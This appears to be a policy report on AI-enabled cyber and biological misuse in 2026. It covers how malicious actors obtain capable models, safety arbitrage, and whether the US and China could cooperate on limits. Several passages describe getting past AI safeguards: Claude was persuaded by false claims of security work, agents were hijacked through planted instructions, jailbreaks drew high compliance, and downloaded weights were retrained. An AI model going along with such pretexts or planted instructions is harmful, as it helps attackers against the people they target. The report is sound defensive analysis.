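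In September 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra the highest danger rating in its safety framework, "Critical", which no earlier OpenAI model had received for hacking. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model qualifies if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. In expert-led assessments, Astra found unknown flaws in a protected browser and used them to run commands on the underlying computer. It also gained full control of a protected operating system from an ordinary account.

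Irregular, an outside firm that tested Astra in cooperation with OpenAI, found a large improvement but was more cautious about how capable the model is. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved none of the hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully protected target. The two companies' findings may be compatible, since they tested different systems and have no shared definition of "well protected". Irregular also found that skill at avoiding detection hardly changed, rising from 51% to 52%. AISI's ranges do not test this skill, so progress on undefended networks may overstate progress against defended ones.

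### Did AI cause the outages of November 2026?

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, computer failures stopped email around the world, grounded flights across the United States and delayed bank payments. Many people suspected an attack. The organisations affected and the US government said there was no sign of one, and no public evidence contradicts them. Another explanation soon became popular: AI had found so many flaws that organisations were breaking their own systems in the rush to install repairs, known as patches. The evidence for this varies from case to case.

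| Organisation | Stated cause | Public evidence of a link to AI-found flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 12 November | Old software defect, heavy traffic and reduced server capacity | None |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), 13 November | Faulty installation of network equipment | None; the work was a planned upgrade |
| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | Software bug | Indirect: banks were rushing to install patches |
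| Apple, 17 November | Internal update | None |
| National Security Agency (NSA), 17 November | Scheduled maintenance | The intelligence chief blamed patches for flaws that AI had helped to find |

The NSA case is the strongest evidence that patching caused outages. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some of the agency's systems had failed to restart after patching that followed an October alert about PHP, a language that many websites run on. KSL reports that AI had helped to find the PHP flaws. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a similar explanation for the banks' outages. In The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), an unnamed source at a major bank described a rush to deal with recent patches. This makes it plausible that a bad patch caused JPMorgan's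 bug but does not show that one did.

Microsoft's outage began with a defect that had gone unnoticed for months. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026), the defect surfaced when traffic was high and about 14% of server capacity was offline, and a mechanism meant to contain the failure did not work. KSL adds that the defect was in a network fix that Microsoft had begun to install over the summer. The company denied that AI agents were responsible but did not say what the fix was for. It is therefore possible, but wholly unproven, that the fix addressed a flaw found by AI. AI appears to have had no part in the FAA's failure. Jalopnik's *FAA Details Arkansas Network Problems That Ground Stopped An Entire Country* reports that a contractor installed a device despite an unsolved configuration problem, and that a faulty cable and an unnecessary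 default setting turned this into a national shutdown.

Some of the reporting was more certain than this evidence allows. *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, a *Wall Street Journal* article carried by Hindustan Times, stated as fact that patches for AI-found flaws had driven the outages. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found no public proof that such patches caused all of them, Inc. Russia reports. An independent inquiry might have established the cause, but the federal board that reviews serious cyber incidents has had no members since January 2025 (Hanson, 2026, *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*).

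On 19 November a source close to the White House said that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had been "fired", according to The Straits Times' *Trump ousts cyber director after tech outages spark criticism*. KJZZ reports that tech outages led to his replacement. A person familiar with the decision told the *Wall Street Journal* that he lacked the credentials for the job. He had also clashed with colleagues and technology companies over how closely the government should oversee AI models.

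### Whether attackers or defenders gain first

The surge in patches that people blamed for the outages is also evidence that defenders are using AI. Microsoft's November release fixed 1,235 flaws, up from 63 in November 2025, according to Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026). Inc. Russia reports that Anthropic's research systems had helped find more than 5,000 flaws in 680 open-source projects by early November. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to look for weaknesses in a test copy of its research platform, and found and fixed several. Once a defender fixes a flaw, attackers can no longer use it on that system, so a large but finite stock of old flaws could in time favour the defence.

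Experts disagree about whether AI currently helps attackers or defenders more. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cyber official who now works for an investment firm, told Reuters that AI is a more "valuable friend" to defenders. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, thinks AI is better at exploiting flaws than at repairing them, KSL reports. They could both be right, because AI can help a defender find flaws very quickly, but somebody still has to write, test and install each repair without breaking the system. An attacker needs only one flaw that works and doesn't much care if the system crashes.

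Access to the best models can give defenders a head start. Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview and began a programme worth more than $100 million to secure critical software, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI opened Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers first, with wider access for defenders to follow. These restrictions depend on knowing who the users are, but the GTG-1002 operators persuaded Claude to help by claiming to work for security firms. The head start is also short. AISI found that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones in hacking ability by only four to seven months.

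Whether a head start of a few months is enough depends on how fast people install patches. Imagine that a company uses a restricted model to find a flaw in January and publishes a patch in February, but a hospital doesn't install it until August. If an open-weight model that can find the same flaw appears in June, the hospital is exposed for two months. It may be exposed from February, because attackers can study the patch for clues to the flaw, and Google says criminals are using AI to do this. A head start in finding flaws therefore helps mainly until the patch comes out, after which the users slowest to install it are at risk.

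But installing every patch at once would itself cause outages. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck, a security research firm, counted about 100,000 publicly disclosed flaws in 2026, of which attackers were known to have exploited 1,363, or about 1.4%. Defenders would have a manageable job if they could tell which flaws those were. However, the count includes only exploitation discovered so far, and AI may make it worthwhile to attack flaws that criminals used to ignore.

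Old equipment makes defence harder. Clayton told Congress that outdated systems are ageing faster as computers become more capable, and such systems are often the most likely to fail when somebody changes them. Patches also don't fix weak passwords. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, urges every organisation that uses business software to strengthen its defences within months. That is a sensible goal for a large bank, but a small hospital or a government with few security staff will probably take longer, even with access to the same models.

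### How the cyber danger differs from the biological one

Cyber misuse is already common. Anthropic has banned 832 accounts for it, but disclosed only five biological cases in September 2026. The two counts cover different periods and follow different rules, but these differences can't explain such a large gap. Governments can therefore learn from real cyberattacks and see whether a safeguard reduces them. In biology, they have to act on laboratory trials and forecasts, because comparable evidence would come only after attacks had happened.

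Most cyber damage is also easier to undo than the damage from a pathogen. Microsoft's accidental outage, for example, was worldwide but lasted about a day and destroyed no email. A deliberate attacker could do worse, and nobody can take back stolen data or revive a patient who died because a hospital's systems were down. Still, engineers can disconnect and rebuild a computer network, while a contagious pathogen would keep spreading even if the attacker wanted to stop it.

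It can be hard to identify who carried out a biological or cyber attack. Biological investigators may first have to establish that there was an attack, since outbreaks also start naturally or by accident. Cyber intruders leave digital traces, but AI makes some of these less useful for identifying them. A skilled, large-scale intrusion used to suggest that a state was responsible, but criminals can now carry one out too. When reports of the breach at the CIA first appeared in November, it was not clear who was responsible.

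States use hacking tools themselves, which for diplomacy is the most important difference between cyber and biological misuse. GTG-1002 was a spying operation, if Anthropic's attribution is right, and so was the Russian-aligned campaign of 2026. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have already renounced biological weapons, so a government that helps keep them from terrorists gives up no capability it openly seeks. No comparable treaty bans hacking. When Washington or Beijing proposes to keep a powerful hacking model away from criminals, the other has reason to ask whether the proposal would also weaken its own spying.

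## How capable models reach malicious actors

Malicious actors can gain access to a capable model's abilities in four ways. They can misuse an account on a hosted model, download an open-weight model, steal the weights of a closed one, or benefit when another company copies a closed model through *distillation*, which means training another model on the closed model's outputs so that it acquires part of the closed model's ability. These routes differ in what the actor needs, what the developer or a government can still see, and whether anyone can reverse the access.

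### Accounts on hosted models

To misuse a model through its provider's service, a malicious actor needs only an account and a story that gets past the safeguards, such as the GTG-1002 group's claim to work for security firms. A stolen login or an account under a false name makes the actor harder to identify.

The developer's monitoring works best against long campaigns, which produce a lot of suspicious traffic, and worst against someone who needs only a few answers. Closing an account is only a partial remedy, because the user keeps what the model has already provided and can open another account or switch models.

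A cruder measure is to exclude a whole group of users, as the June 2026 suspension of foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models did. Nationality is a poor guide to danger, so such a ban shuts out foreign security researchers along with foreign criminals, and it doesn't stop a dangerous American or a foreigner using an American's login. It could slow distillation, which requires a great many outputs, but only if the developer can tell who holds each account.

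### Downloads of open-weight models

The files are free, so a person mainly needs enough computing power to run them. GLM-5, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in February 2026, has 744 billion parameters, according to *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). That is far too many for an ordinary home computer, so the user would have to rent powerful machines or settle for a smaller model. However, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models able to run on consumer hardware match the frontier within a year.

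The developer cannot see what people do with private copies of its model. A company that rents out computing power might notice suspicious activity, and the police can still investigate the user, but the last reliable chance to withhold the model is before its release. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that by March 2026 Hugging Face held more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares the problem with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress set up a $5 billion programme to remove. Models are harder to find than that equipment because anyone can rename one and build it into another product.

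### Theft of a closed model's weights

A thief would have to copy the weights out of the developer's systems, by hacking or with an insider's help, and then find hardware to run them. Security reviews put Anthropic and OpenAI at or below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale for how well companies protect their weights, according to a *Financial Times* article summarised in Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. This suggests that the companies can deter criminals but perhaps not a skilled state operation. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the article relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it.

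Theft is therefore probably the hardest route for a terrorist group or a gang. They might benefit if a state stole a model and then leaked it, though the state would have good reason to keep it to itself. A developer that notices the intrusion in time may be able to stop the copying. Once the model has been copied, the developer has no more control over the copy than over an open-weight model, and may not know it exists. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, told the *Financial Times* that stronger protection would mean cutting systems off from outside networks and limiting employees' access, Gupta reports. These steps could also slow the companies' research.

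### Distillation

Distilling a frontier model means training another model on a large number of its outputs, which requires computing power and skilled engineers. It takes a company to do this, and a malicious actor benefits only if the company makes the resulting model available. The original developer can block accounts that send suspicious volumes of questions, but it cannot take back the outputs or the model trained on them. The copy may also be less safe than the original, because a model can be trained to answer as well as another without being trained to refuse as often.

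Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but copying a competitor's model without permission is disputed. Just Security describes copying campaigns, disclosed in February 2026, that used fraudulent accounts and evaded developers' defences. In July the Trump administration accused Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi, of copying Anthropic's Fable. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, defended ordinary distillation as vital to open innovation but condemned "large-scale, covert" copying. According to MeriTalk, Bessent said that officials were finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones and raised the possibility of sanctions. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in September three US security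 agencies, including the FBI, accused China-based companies of systematically extracting capabilities from frontier models.

Nobody has shown publicly how much of China's AI progress comes from distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee says much of it does, but traces of one model in another are weak evidence of deliberate copying, since AI-written text is all over the internet and ends up in training data. Remler calls distillation a way around China's shortage of computing power, yet he also describes the leading Chinese developers as building "genuinely sophisticated systems". How much China relies on distillation matters for preventing misuse, because if it explains most of the catching up, blocking it would keep dangerous abilities out of open-weight models for longer. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubts that the American plan of that spring would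 worry Chinese laboratories much.

### How much time restriction buys

Several organisations have estimated how far open-weight models trail closed ones by asking how long ago the best closed model performed at the same level.

| What was compared | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|
| General ability, October 2025 (Epoch AI) | About 3 months |
| General ability, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months on average |
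| Hacking, two Chinese models, July 2026 (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking, GLM-5.3, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |

AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. It estimated how far open-weight models trail frontier models as a range because it used two kinds of test. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, while on longer simulated attacks it was closer to Claude Opus 4.5 from the previous November. AISI had found a gap of 6 to 10 months for earlier open-weight models.

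When a hosted model crosses a danger threshold, its developer may admit only vetted users. If the usual lag holds, anyone will be able to download a model of similar ability four to seven months later. Restricting access therefore delays malicious actors by at most that long, and by less if the developer opens access sooner or a malicious actor gets hold of an account.

In cybersecurity, four months is long enough to find and fix many flaws, but not for the slowest users to install the patches. In biology, companies that make DNA to order could update their checks and health agencies could review their plans in the same time, but developing, testing and manufacturing a new vaccine would normally take longer.

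Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April 2026, gives a rough test of this reasoning. In September an American developer reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete software exploits at a comparable level, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. That is a gap of five months, but the comparison comes from a competitor and covers only one kind of task. By the end of September the South Korean intruder's models included GLM-5.3. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

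The average lag of open models may be a poor guide to a particular danger, because they trail by different amounts in different skills and progress is uneven. By the time AISI compared GLM-5.2 with models from February and earlier, Mythos Preview had already made one of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the institute had seen, so the comparison could not show how soon an open model would match Mythos Preview. The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Interconnects argues that standard evaluations give an incomplete picture of both open and closed models, because they use simple set-ups without the programming tools that models train with.

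There is no comparable estimate for biological weapons. Remler notes that the most rigorous studies of biological risk have left out Chinese models, but he reports that DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6% on the text-only questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, against a human average of 22.6%. He argues that governments should focus more on what Chinese models can do and less on how far behind they are. This is right for misuse, because a model six months behind the frontier may already be able to help someone cause serious harm. If so, restricting the newest model would not delay that particular harm.

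### Tests of safeguards

The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek's models in September 2025. Remler emphasizes its finding that DeepSeek agents were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions. That test was of hijacking, in which an outsider turns an agent against its user by planting instructions in something it reads. It measured a risk of using DeepSeek, not how readily the model helps a criminal who asks. CAISI came closer to measuring that when it made openly malicious requests using a common technique for getting around refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models.

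CAISI's report on Kimi K2 Thinking followed in December 2025. Remler cites its finding that the model repeats Chinese government positions, which has little to do with misuse. According to Lawfare, a joint American and British evaluation found that the newer Kimi K3 was roughly as capable as US frontier models from about six months earlier.

MacCarthy and Schonander cited Kimi K2.5's weak refusals, and Remler reports an erratic pattern of refusals across Chinese developers. When they moved to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, refusal rates on one set of harmful biology questions fell from 98% to 6% for Tencent's models and from 96% to 7% for ByteDance's. The rates recovered after public benchmarks exposed the fall, and by late 2025 Kimi K2 Thinking and Alibaba's Qwen3 refused most such questions. Remler concludes that Chinese developers add safety measures afterwards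 to match published scores. If he is right, publishing test results improves their behaviour. His statement that they "have done nothing" about biological risks is too strong given these figures.

Chinese organisations run tests as well. Remler's chart of hacking ability draws on standardised tests by Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, and on an independent academic evaluation of Kimi K2.5. But some of the American scores come from developers who tested their own models with their own agent software. Remler acknowledges that better software raises a model's score on identical tasks, so the American lead may be smaller than the chart shows. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology also tests models, but it publishes only brief results and doesn't name the models, so a foreign government cannot tell which developers need to improve.

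All of these tests measure how a model behaves as its developer released it, but people who download a model can remove its safeguards at modest cost. Researchers are therefore trying to keep dangerous knowledge out of models. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data and trained models from scratch. The filtered models were far more resistant to later training on this material than models protected by earlier methods, with no measurable loss of other abilities. However, they could still use the information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool, and they were much smaller than frontier models.

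Filtering training data is probably better suited to preventing biological misuse than hacking. A developer can leave out specialised literature on pathogens and still have a useful general model. But the ability to attack software builds on ordinary programming skill, which many customers pay for.

### Are Chinese models the main source of danger?

Bessent made the broadest claim about Chinese models in his CNBC interview of 20 November 2026, where he said that any AI-based attack seen today originates in them, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos*. This is wrong, because GTG-1002 and the extortion ring of 2025 used Claude, and even the South Korean intruder made some use of Grok. It is plausible, though, that attackers now make substantial use of Chinese open-weight models. Public evidence may understate this use, because no developer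 can report on the misuse of private copies.

Eight days earlier, Bessent had told the Heritage Foundation, a Washington think tank, that a Chinese model was behind an attack on refrigerators in French grocery shops. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times objected in *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI* that he gave no public technical evidence. French authorities blamed a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards for the attack, which hit about 700 shops in October. The evidence Martin (2026) lists in *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* includes Farsi text and infrastructure previously used to scout other industrial equipment, but no AI model. The attackers did use a Chinese-made scanning tool, according to UA.News' *France links attack on supermarket freezers to Iran*. Bessent may have had other intelligence, or someone may have confused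 a Chinese tool with a Chinese model. The attack may not have needed AI at all, since security experts thought it looked easy and several of the refrigeration units were obsolete or ran outdated software, according to The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks*.

*Red Lines* makes a more careful case against Chinese models. It treats help to terrorists and criminals as one of six kinds of risk, most of which concern the Chinese state's power. It attributes the risk of such help to open release combined with weak safeguards. Neither cause is unique to China. Remler says that American open-weight models are also vulnerable to retraining, although he thinks weaker default safeguards make the problem worse in Chinese ones. He mostly recommends gathering more information, for example through official risk assessments within 72 hours of a Chinese model's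 release. These measures would warn defenders sooner but would not stop anyone from obtaining a released model.

Open-weight models also help defenders. During the July break-in, Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines to analyse the attack. Lawfare reports that this took hours rather than the usual days and avoided sending sensitive data to another firm. It cites this defensive use and the low price of such models as reasons not to ban foreign ones outright. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can help to stop millions more. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* replies that a hospital can't change its tactics within a week, as a ransomware gang can. Delangue's argument is strongest for organisations with skilled staff, like his own. It doesn't apply to biology, where a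 defender with a better model may still need months to produce a treatment.

The Chinese government presents openness as a way to share the benefits of AI, and its 2025 action plan, cited by Global Times, calls for open cooperation. Chinese companies also have commercial reasons to release open models. Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission that American companies are racing to build the most capable systems, while Chinese companies are competing for reach with free models that are good enough for many uses. Beijing's interests could change as the models improve. Lawfare mentions reports that Beijing is considering export controls on new open-weight models. Another Lawfare article predicts that Chinese regulators will eventually restrict the most capable releases, partly because hacking with Chinese models would embarrass the Communist Party.

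### Safety arbitrage

Malicious actors engage in *safety arbitrage* when they choose whichever country's models have the weakest safeguards. If Claude refuses to help someone break into a bank and a Chinese model of similar ability agrees, Claude's refusal delays the attacker by only a few minutes. An American model may likewise do what a Chinese one refuses. If nine out of ten capable models refuse a request, the attacker can use the tenth, so raising the average standard of safeguards may achieve very little.

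Malicious actors don't always choose among models this way. Remler describes Chinese influence campaigns whose operators used American models, largely because these were free and easy to use, even though open-weight alternatives existed. The American companies detected the campaigns and shut them down. The GTG-1002 group also chose a closely monitored model, Claude, presumably because it was good at the work. The South Korean intruder's use of both Chinese and American models could indicate arbitrage, but it could equally reflect price or habit.

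Safeguards in one country still catch people who value quality or convenience over secrecy, but they do less against someone who is patient and knows the alternatives. As open-weight models approach the best hosted models in ability, that person gives up less by switching to one.

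## Why rivals might limit access together

Malicious actors who are refused by one country's AI models can turn to another's, a problem known as safety arbitrage. The protection Washington gets from restricting American models therefore depends partly on what Beijing does, and vice versa. This mutual dependence is the basis of the case for joint limits, which doesn't require goodwill. Two governments that spy on each other and compete for markets may still both want to keep terrorist groups from having an AI model that can guide them through making a pathogen.

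### The argument and its premises

The argument holds only if both states are exposed and neither can stop the spread alone. Each must also value the safety it gains more than the money and influence it gives up, and the limits must leave the balance of power between the two roughly unchanged.

Rivals share the risk most clearly in biology, because a contagious pathogen released in one country would soon reach the other. They share cyber risk less evenly. In November 2023 ransomware hit the New York arm of ICBC, China's largest bank, and disrupted trading in US government debt, so a single crime hurt both countries. But criminals can choose their victims, and a gang may spare the country where it lives. A government that expects hackers to leave its country alone has less reason to bargain.

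Chinese specialists describe the danger in much the same terms as Americans. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, argue that neither country benefits if small groups or individuals gain capabilities once confined to advanced state laboratories. Sun wants the two countries to think of themselves as "co-risk bearers" even while they compete. CISS, the Tsinghua centre that runs the unofficial talks with Brookings, has also published a study of the subject, *Misuse of Advanced AI by Non-State Actors* (2026). An opinion article from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), argues that governments with very different political systems now worry about the same few dangers, including AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons.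 However, agreement about a danger doesn't show how much either government would give up to reduce it.

Neither the United States nor China can limit access to advanced AI models on its own. Washington can restrict American models, but Chinese open-weight models have been reaching similar hacking ability within four to seven months. Beijing would have the same problem if it restricted Chinese models and American developers released theirs. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) lists risks that no single actor can manage among the usual reasons for rivals to cooperate on strategic technology. Its example is a set of US-Chinese agreements against money laundering through cryptocurrency. Defence depends less on cooperation, because either government can repair its own networks and stockpile protective equipment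 without the other's agreement.

Whether limits on access would change the balance of power depends on the capability. In the exchange with Chan, Zheng concludes that preventing misuse by third parties is mainly a technical matter and has little to do with relative power. This is nearly right for biological weapons, which both states have renounced, but doubtful for hacking, which both practise. Even the same rule could burden one country more than the other. For instance, a limit on open release would hurt Chinese companies, which rely on free downloads to win users, more than most of their American rivals.

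The remaining premise, that safety is worth what a state gives up for it, depends on how large the gains and losses are and on how one state's choice affects the other's risk.

### An illustrative example with two states

The numbers in this example are invented. Two states each have a model that could help someone carry out a catastrophic attack. Each decides whether to restrict its model or release it to everyone. A state that releases its model gains 5 in sales and influence. Each state would lose 100 in a catastrophe. If both restrict, the chance of a catastrophe is still 2%, because no restriction is perfect. A state's expected result is its gain from release, if any, minus 100 times the chance of a catastrophe.

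One release might be enough to raise the risk to 10%, in which case a second would add no further risk because malicious actors would already have what they need. Alternatively, each release might add 4 percentage points, so that the risk is 2% with no release, 6% with one and 10% with two.

| Choices | If one release is enough | If risk adds up |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrict | −2 each | −2 each |
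| One restricts, one releases | Restrictor −10, releaser −5 | Restrictor −6, releaser −1 |
| Both release | −5 each | −5 each |

When one release is enough, a state that is sure the other will restrict should restrict too, since −2 is better than −5. A state that expects the other to release should also release, since it would face the 10% risk anyway and would at least gain the 5. Game theorists call this an assurance game. If *p* is the probability that the other state restricts, restricting gives −2*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or −10 + 8*p*, while releasing always gives −5, so restricting is better only when *p* is above 62.5%. Two states that both want the deal could still fail to reach it because each is only 60% confident in the other. They need reassurance, such as advance notice of releases and evidence that the other side's restrictions work. Punishment matters less, because neither state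 gains by breaking the deal while the other keeps it.

When each state's release adds to the risk, reassurance that the other will restrict is not enough. If the other state restricts, a state gets −1 by releasing and −2 by restricting. If the other releases, it gets −5 by releasing and −6 by restricting. Releasing is better either way, so both release and get −5, although both would have preferred −2. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and solving it requires enforcement. A certain penalty of more than 1 would remove the temptation to release. If the other side detected only half of all violations, the penalty would have to be more than 2.

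The penalty for cheating could be the end of the deal. Developers produce new models every few months, so the two states would repeatedly face the choice of whether to restrict access. A state that cheats gains 1 once, but loses 3 in every later round if the other responds by ending its own restrictions. This deters a government that cares about the future and expects the other to notice the cheating. Both governments can see an open release, but weak safeguards on a hosted model are harder to detect.

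Suppose that one release is enough but one of the states would lose only 50 in a catastrophe, perhaps because criminals tend to spare it. It gets −1 if both restrict and 0 if it releases, so it releases. The more exposed state then releases too, because −5 is better than −10. The more exposed state can restore the deal by paying the other between 1 and 3, as long as the payment depends on the other state actually restricting. A payment above 1 makes restricting worthwhile for the less exposed state, and a payment below 3 leaves the more exposed state better off than if both released.

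Bargaining over such a payment creates another problem, because neither state can observe how much the other fears a catastrophe. A state that would lose 100 in a catastrophe would restrict access without payment if it trusted the other, but it has an incentive to claim that it would lose only 50.

In all three cases, a state that expects the other to restrict should do so too if its own release would add more to its expected loss than the 5 it earns. The added loss is 8 when one release is enough, 4 when risk adds up, and 4 for the state with half as much to lose.

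Safety arbitrage suggests that a patient malicious actor often needs only one model release, while each additional model may add some risk from less careful people. A government might also want a deal on biological misuse but not on cyber misuse, because it might stand to lose far more in a pandemic than in a wave of bank thefts.

The example leaves out two things that make agreement harder. First, companies get most of the gain from a release while the whole population bears the risk, so a government may have to overrule its own industry. Second, a developer elsewhere may have already released a similar model. If one release is enough to create the full 10% risk, the two states can't lower it by holding back, so neither has a reason to.

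RAND has published a more elaborate game model of the race to artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most human intellectual work. The model weighs the perceived advantage of being first against several dangers, including non-experts gaining new weapons of mass destruction, and its results suggest that incentives will continue to favour acceleration. The model covers how fast states develop AI, not whom they let use it. A state could race to build a model and still keep it from the public, so the result counts only indirectly against a deal on misuse.

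### Earlier cooperation between rivals

The United States and the Soviet Union helped write the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, because both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Their delegations presented identical drafts in August 1967, while American forces were fighting a North Vietnamese government that Moscow armed. To reach agreement, Washington had to give up plans for a NATO nuclear fleet with West German participation, which Moscow opposed. The treaty also protected the position of the countries that already had the bomb, so both superpowers gained an advantage as well as safety. China, which had tested its first weapon in 1964, denounced the treaty as unfair and joined only in 1992.

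The treaty is mainly about states, but Zheng argues that decades of practice under it produced a system that kept nuclear weapons from non-state actors. The system Zheng describes includes tight control of materials, national duties to regulate companies and individuals, and a consensus among the major powers that nuclear terrorism is unacceptable.

In April 2004, the UN Security Council, where the United States, Russia and China each have a veto, unanimously adopted Resolution 1540. A few months earlier, investigators had exposed the network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, which sold nuclear technology to several governments. The resolution requires every state to refrain from helping non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to outlaw attempts by these actors to obtain them, and to control related materials and technology. It lets governments decide which measures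 are appropriate and sets no penalty for doing little. A government could argue that an AI model able to guide the production of a biological weapon is a technology it must control, but the resolution would not cover a model that is dangerous only for hacking.

The closest precedent for practical work between the United States and China is a small project on research reactors in Ghana and Nigeria. China had supplied the reactors, which each ran on about a kilogram of highly enriched uranium, a material that can be used in weapons. American and Chinese specialists worked with the International Atomic Energy Agency to convert them to low-enriched fuel. The old fuel went back to China from Ghana in 2017 and from Nigeria in 2018, when the two powers were imposing tariffs on each other. One kilogram is far too little for a bomb, and neither power gave up anything it valued. The project shows that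 technical cooperation can continue during a wider dispute when neither side has to give up much, but it is poor evidence that either would accept a limit on something it values.

In Ghana, the specialists could weigh the fuel, seal it in a container and confirm that none was left, and the country that had supplied it could take it back. Nobody can count or recall the downloaded copies of an open-weight model. Enriching uranium takes a large industrial plant, whereas copying a model takes a computer. Few organisations sell reactor fuel, but many companies build capable models and many more adapt and host them. The nuclear cases support the claim that enemies can share an interest in restraint, but because of these differences they offer much less guidance on how to enforce it.

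### Treating AI chips like uranium

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) accepts that models are easy to copy and looks for something physical to control. Dan Hendrycks runs an American AI safety organisation, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang has led AI companies. The paper argues that the threat of sabotage can restrain powerful states, which have much to lose, but that terrorists are less predictable, so governments should limit what terrorists can do. Its term "rogue actors" covers small pariah states as well as terrorists.

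Under one proposal, governments would track advanced AI chips and stop smuggling, developers would protect the weights of their most dangerous models, and companies would put safeguards on the models they offer to the public. These measures are meant to give governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment.

According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the United States cooperated with the Soviet Union and China on nuclear, biological and chemical arms out of self-preservation. After the Soviet collapse, the American Nunn-Lugar programme helped to secure enriched uranium and chemical weapons in Russia, because the United States would have been in danger if they had gone missing. They think that if the United States treated advanced chips with similar care, China might do the same. The analogy is imperfect because Russia was weak and needed money when it accepted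 American help, while China is a strong competitor and the main target of American chip controls.

Chip controls are also a less direct barrier to terrorists than uranium controls. Nobody can make a nuclear bomb without fissile material, but a malicious actor can use AI without owning an advanced chip. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of more than 95% between the computing power used for AI models and their performance on standard tests. This supports the view that chip controls limit who can train a powerful model, but it is little evidence that they limit who can use one that somebody else has released.

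Limiting open release is the more important part of their proposal for preventing misuse. They think securing weights against the most capable states would take years of extreme effort. They also think publicly releasing a model that can help with weapons of mass destruction may be far worse than a rival state stealing it, because terrorists are much more likely than a rival state to use biological weapons. They suggest an international ban on releasing the weights of models that match an expert virologist.

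The reasoning is sound, but the limit is hard to define. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from early 2025, scored above the human average on the text-only part of the best-known virology test. If a score like this defined the limit, developers would already have crossed it. If the limit meant real help with a weapon, governments would need evidence that laboratory trials have not yet provided. They would have to agree on which test counts, and each side would look for one that put its own models within the limit.

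### How much trust cooperation needs

In the essays that Brookings and Tsinghua published in January 2026, Chan bases his case on both countries' interest in protecting their infrastructure, public safety and stability. He notes that they have already shared limited information about terrorism, cybercrime and drugs. His practical proposals are common safety guidelines, shared threat information and an emergency line, none of which would require either government to give up a weapon or slow its research.

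Michael O'Hanlon, a defence specialist at Brookings, supports these proposals but doubts they will be enough. Biological laboratories and computers lack the large, distinctive physical signs that make it possible to monitor other weapons, and governments have never agreed on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention. He thinks efforts to deter or detect misuse are likely to succeed only if the major powers act with shared purpose instead of using new technologies against each other. He therefore ends by suggesting, in what he calls a provocation, that China and Taiwan should find a form of coexistence both can accept.

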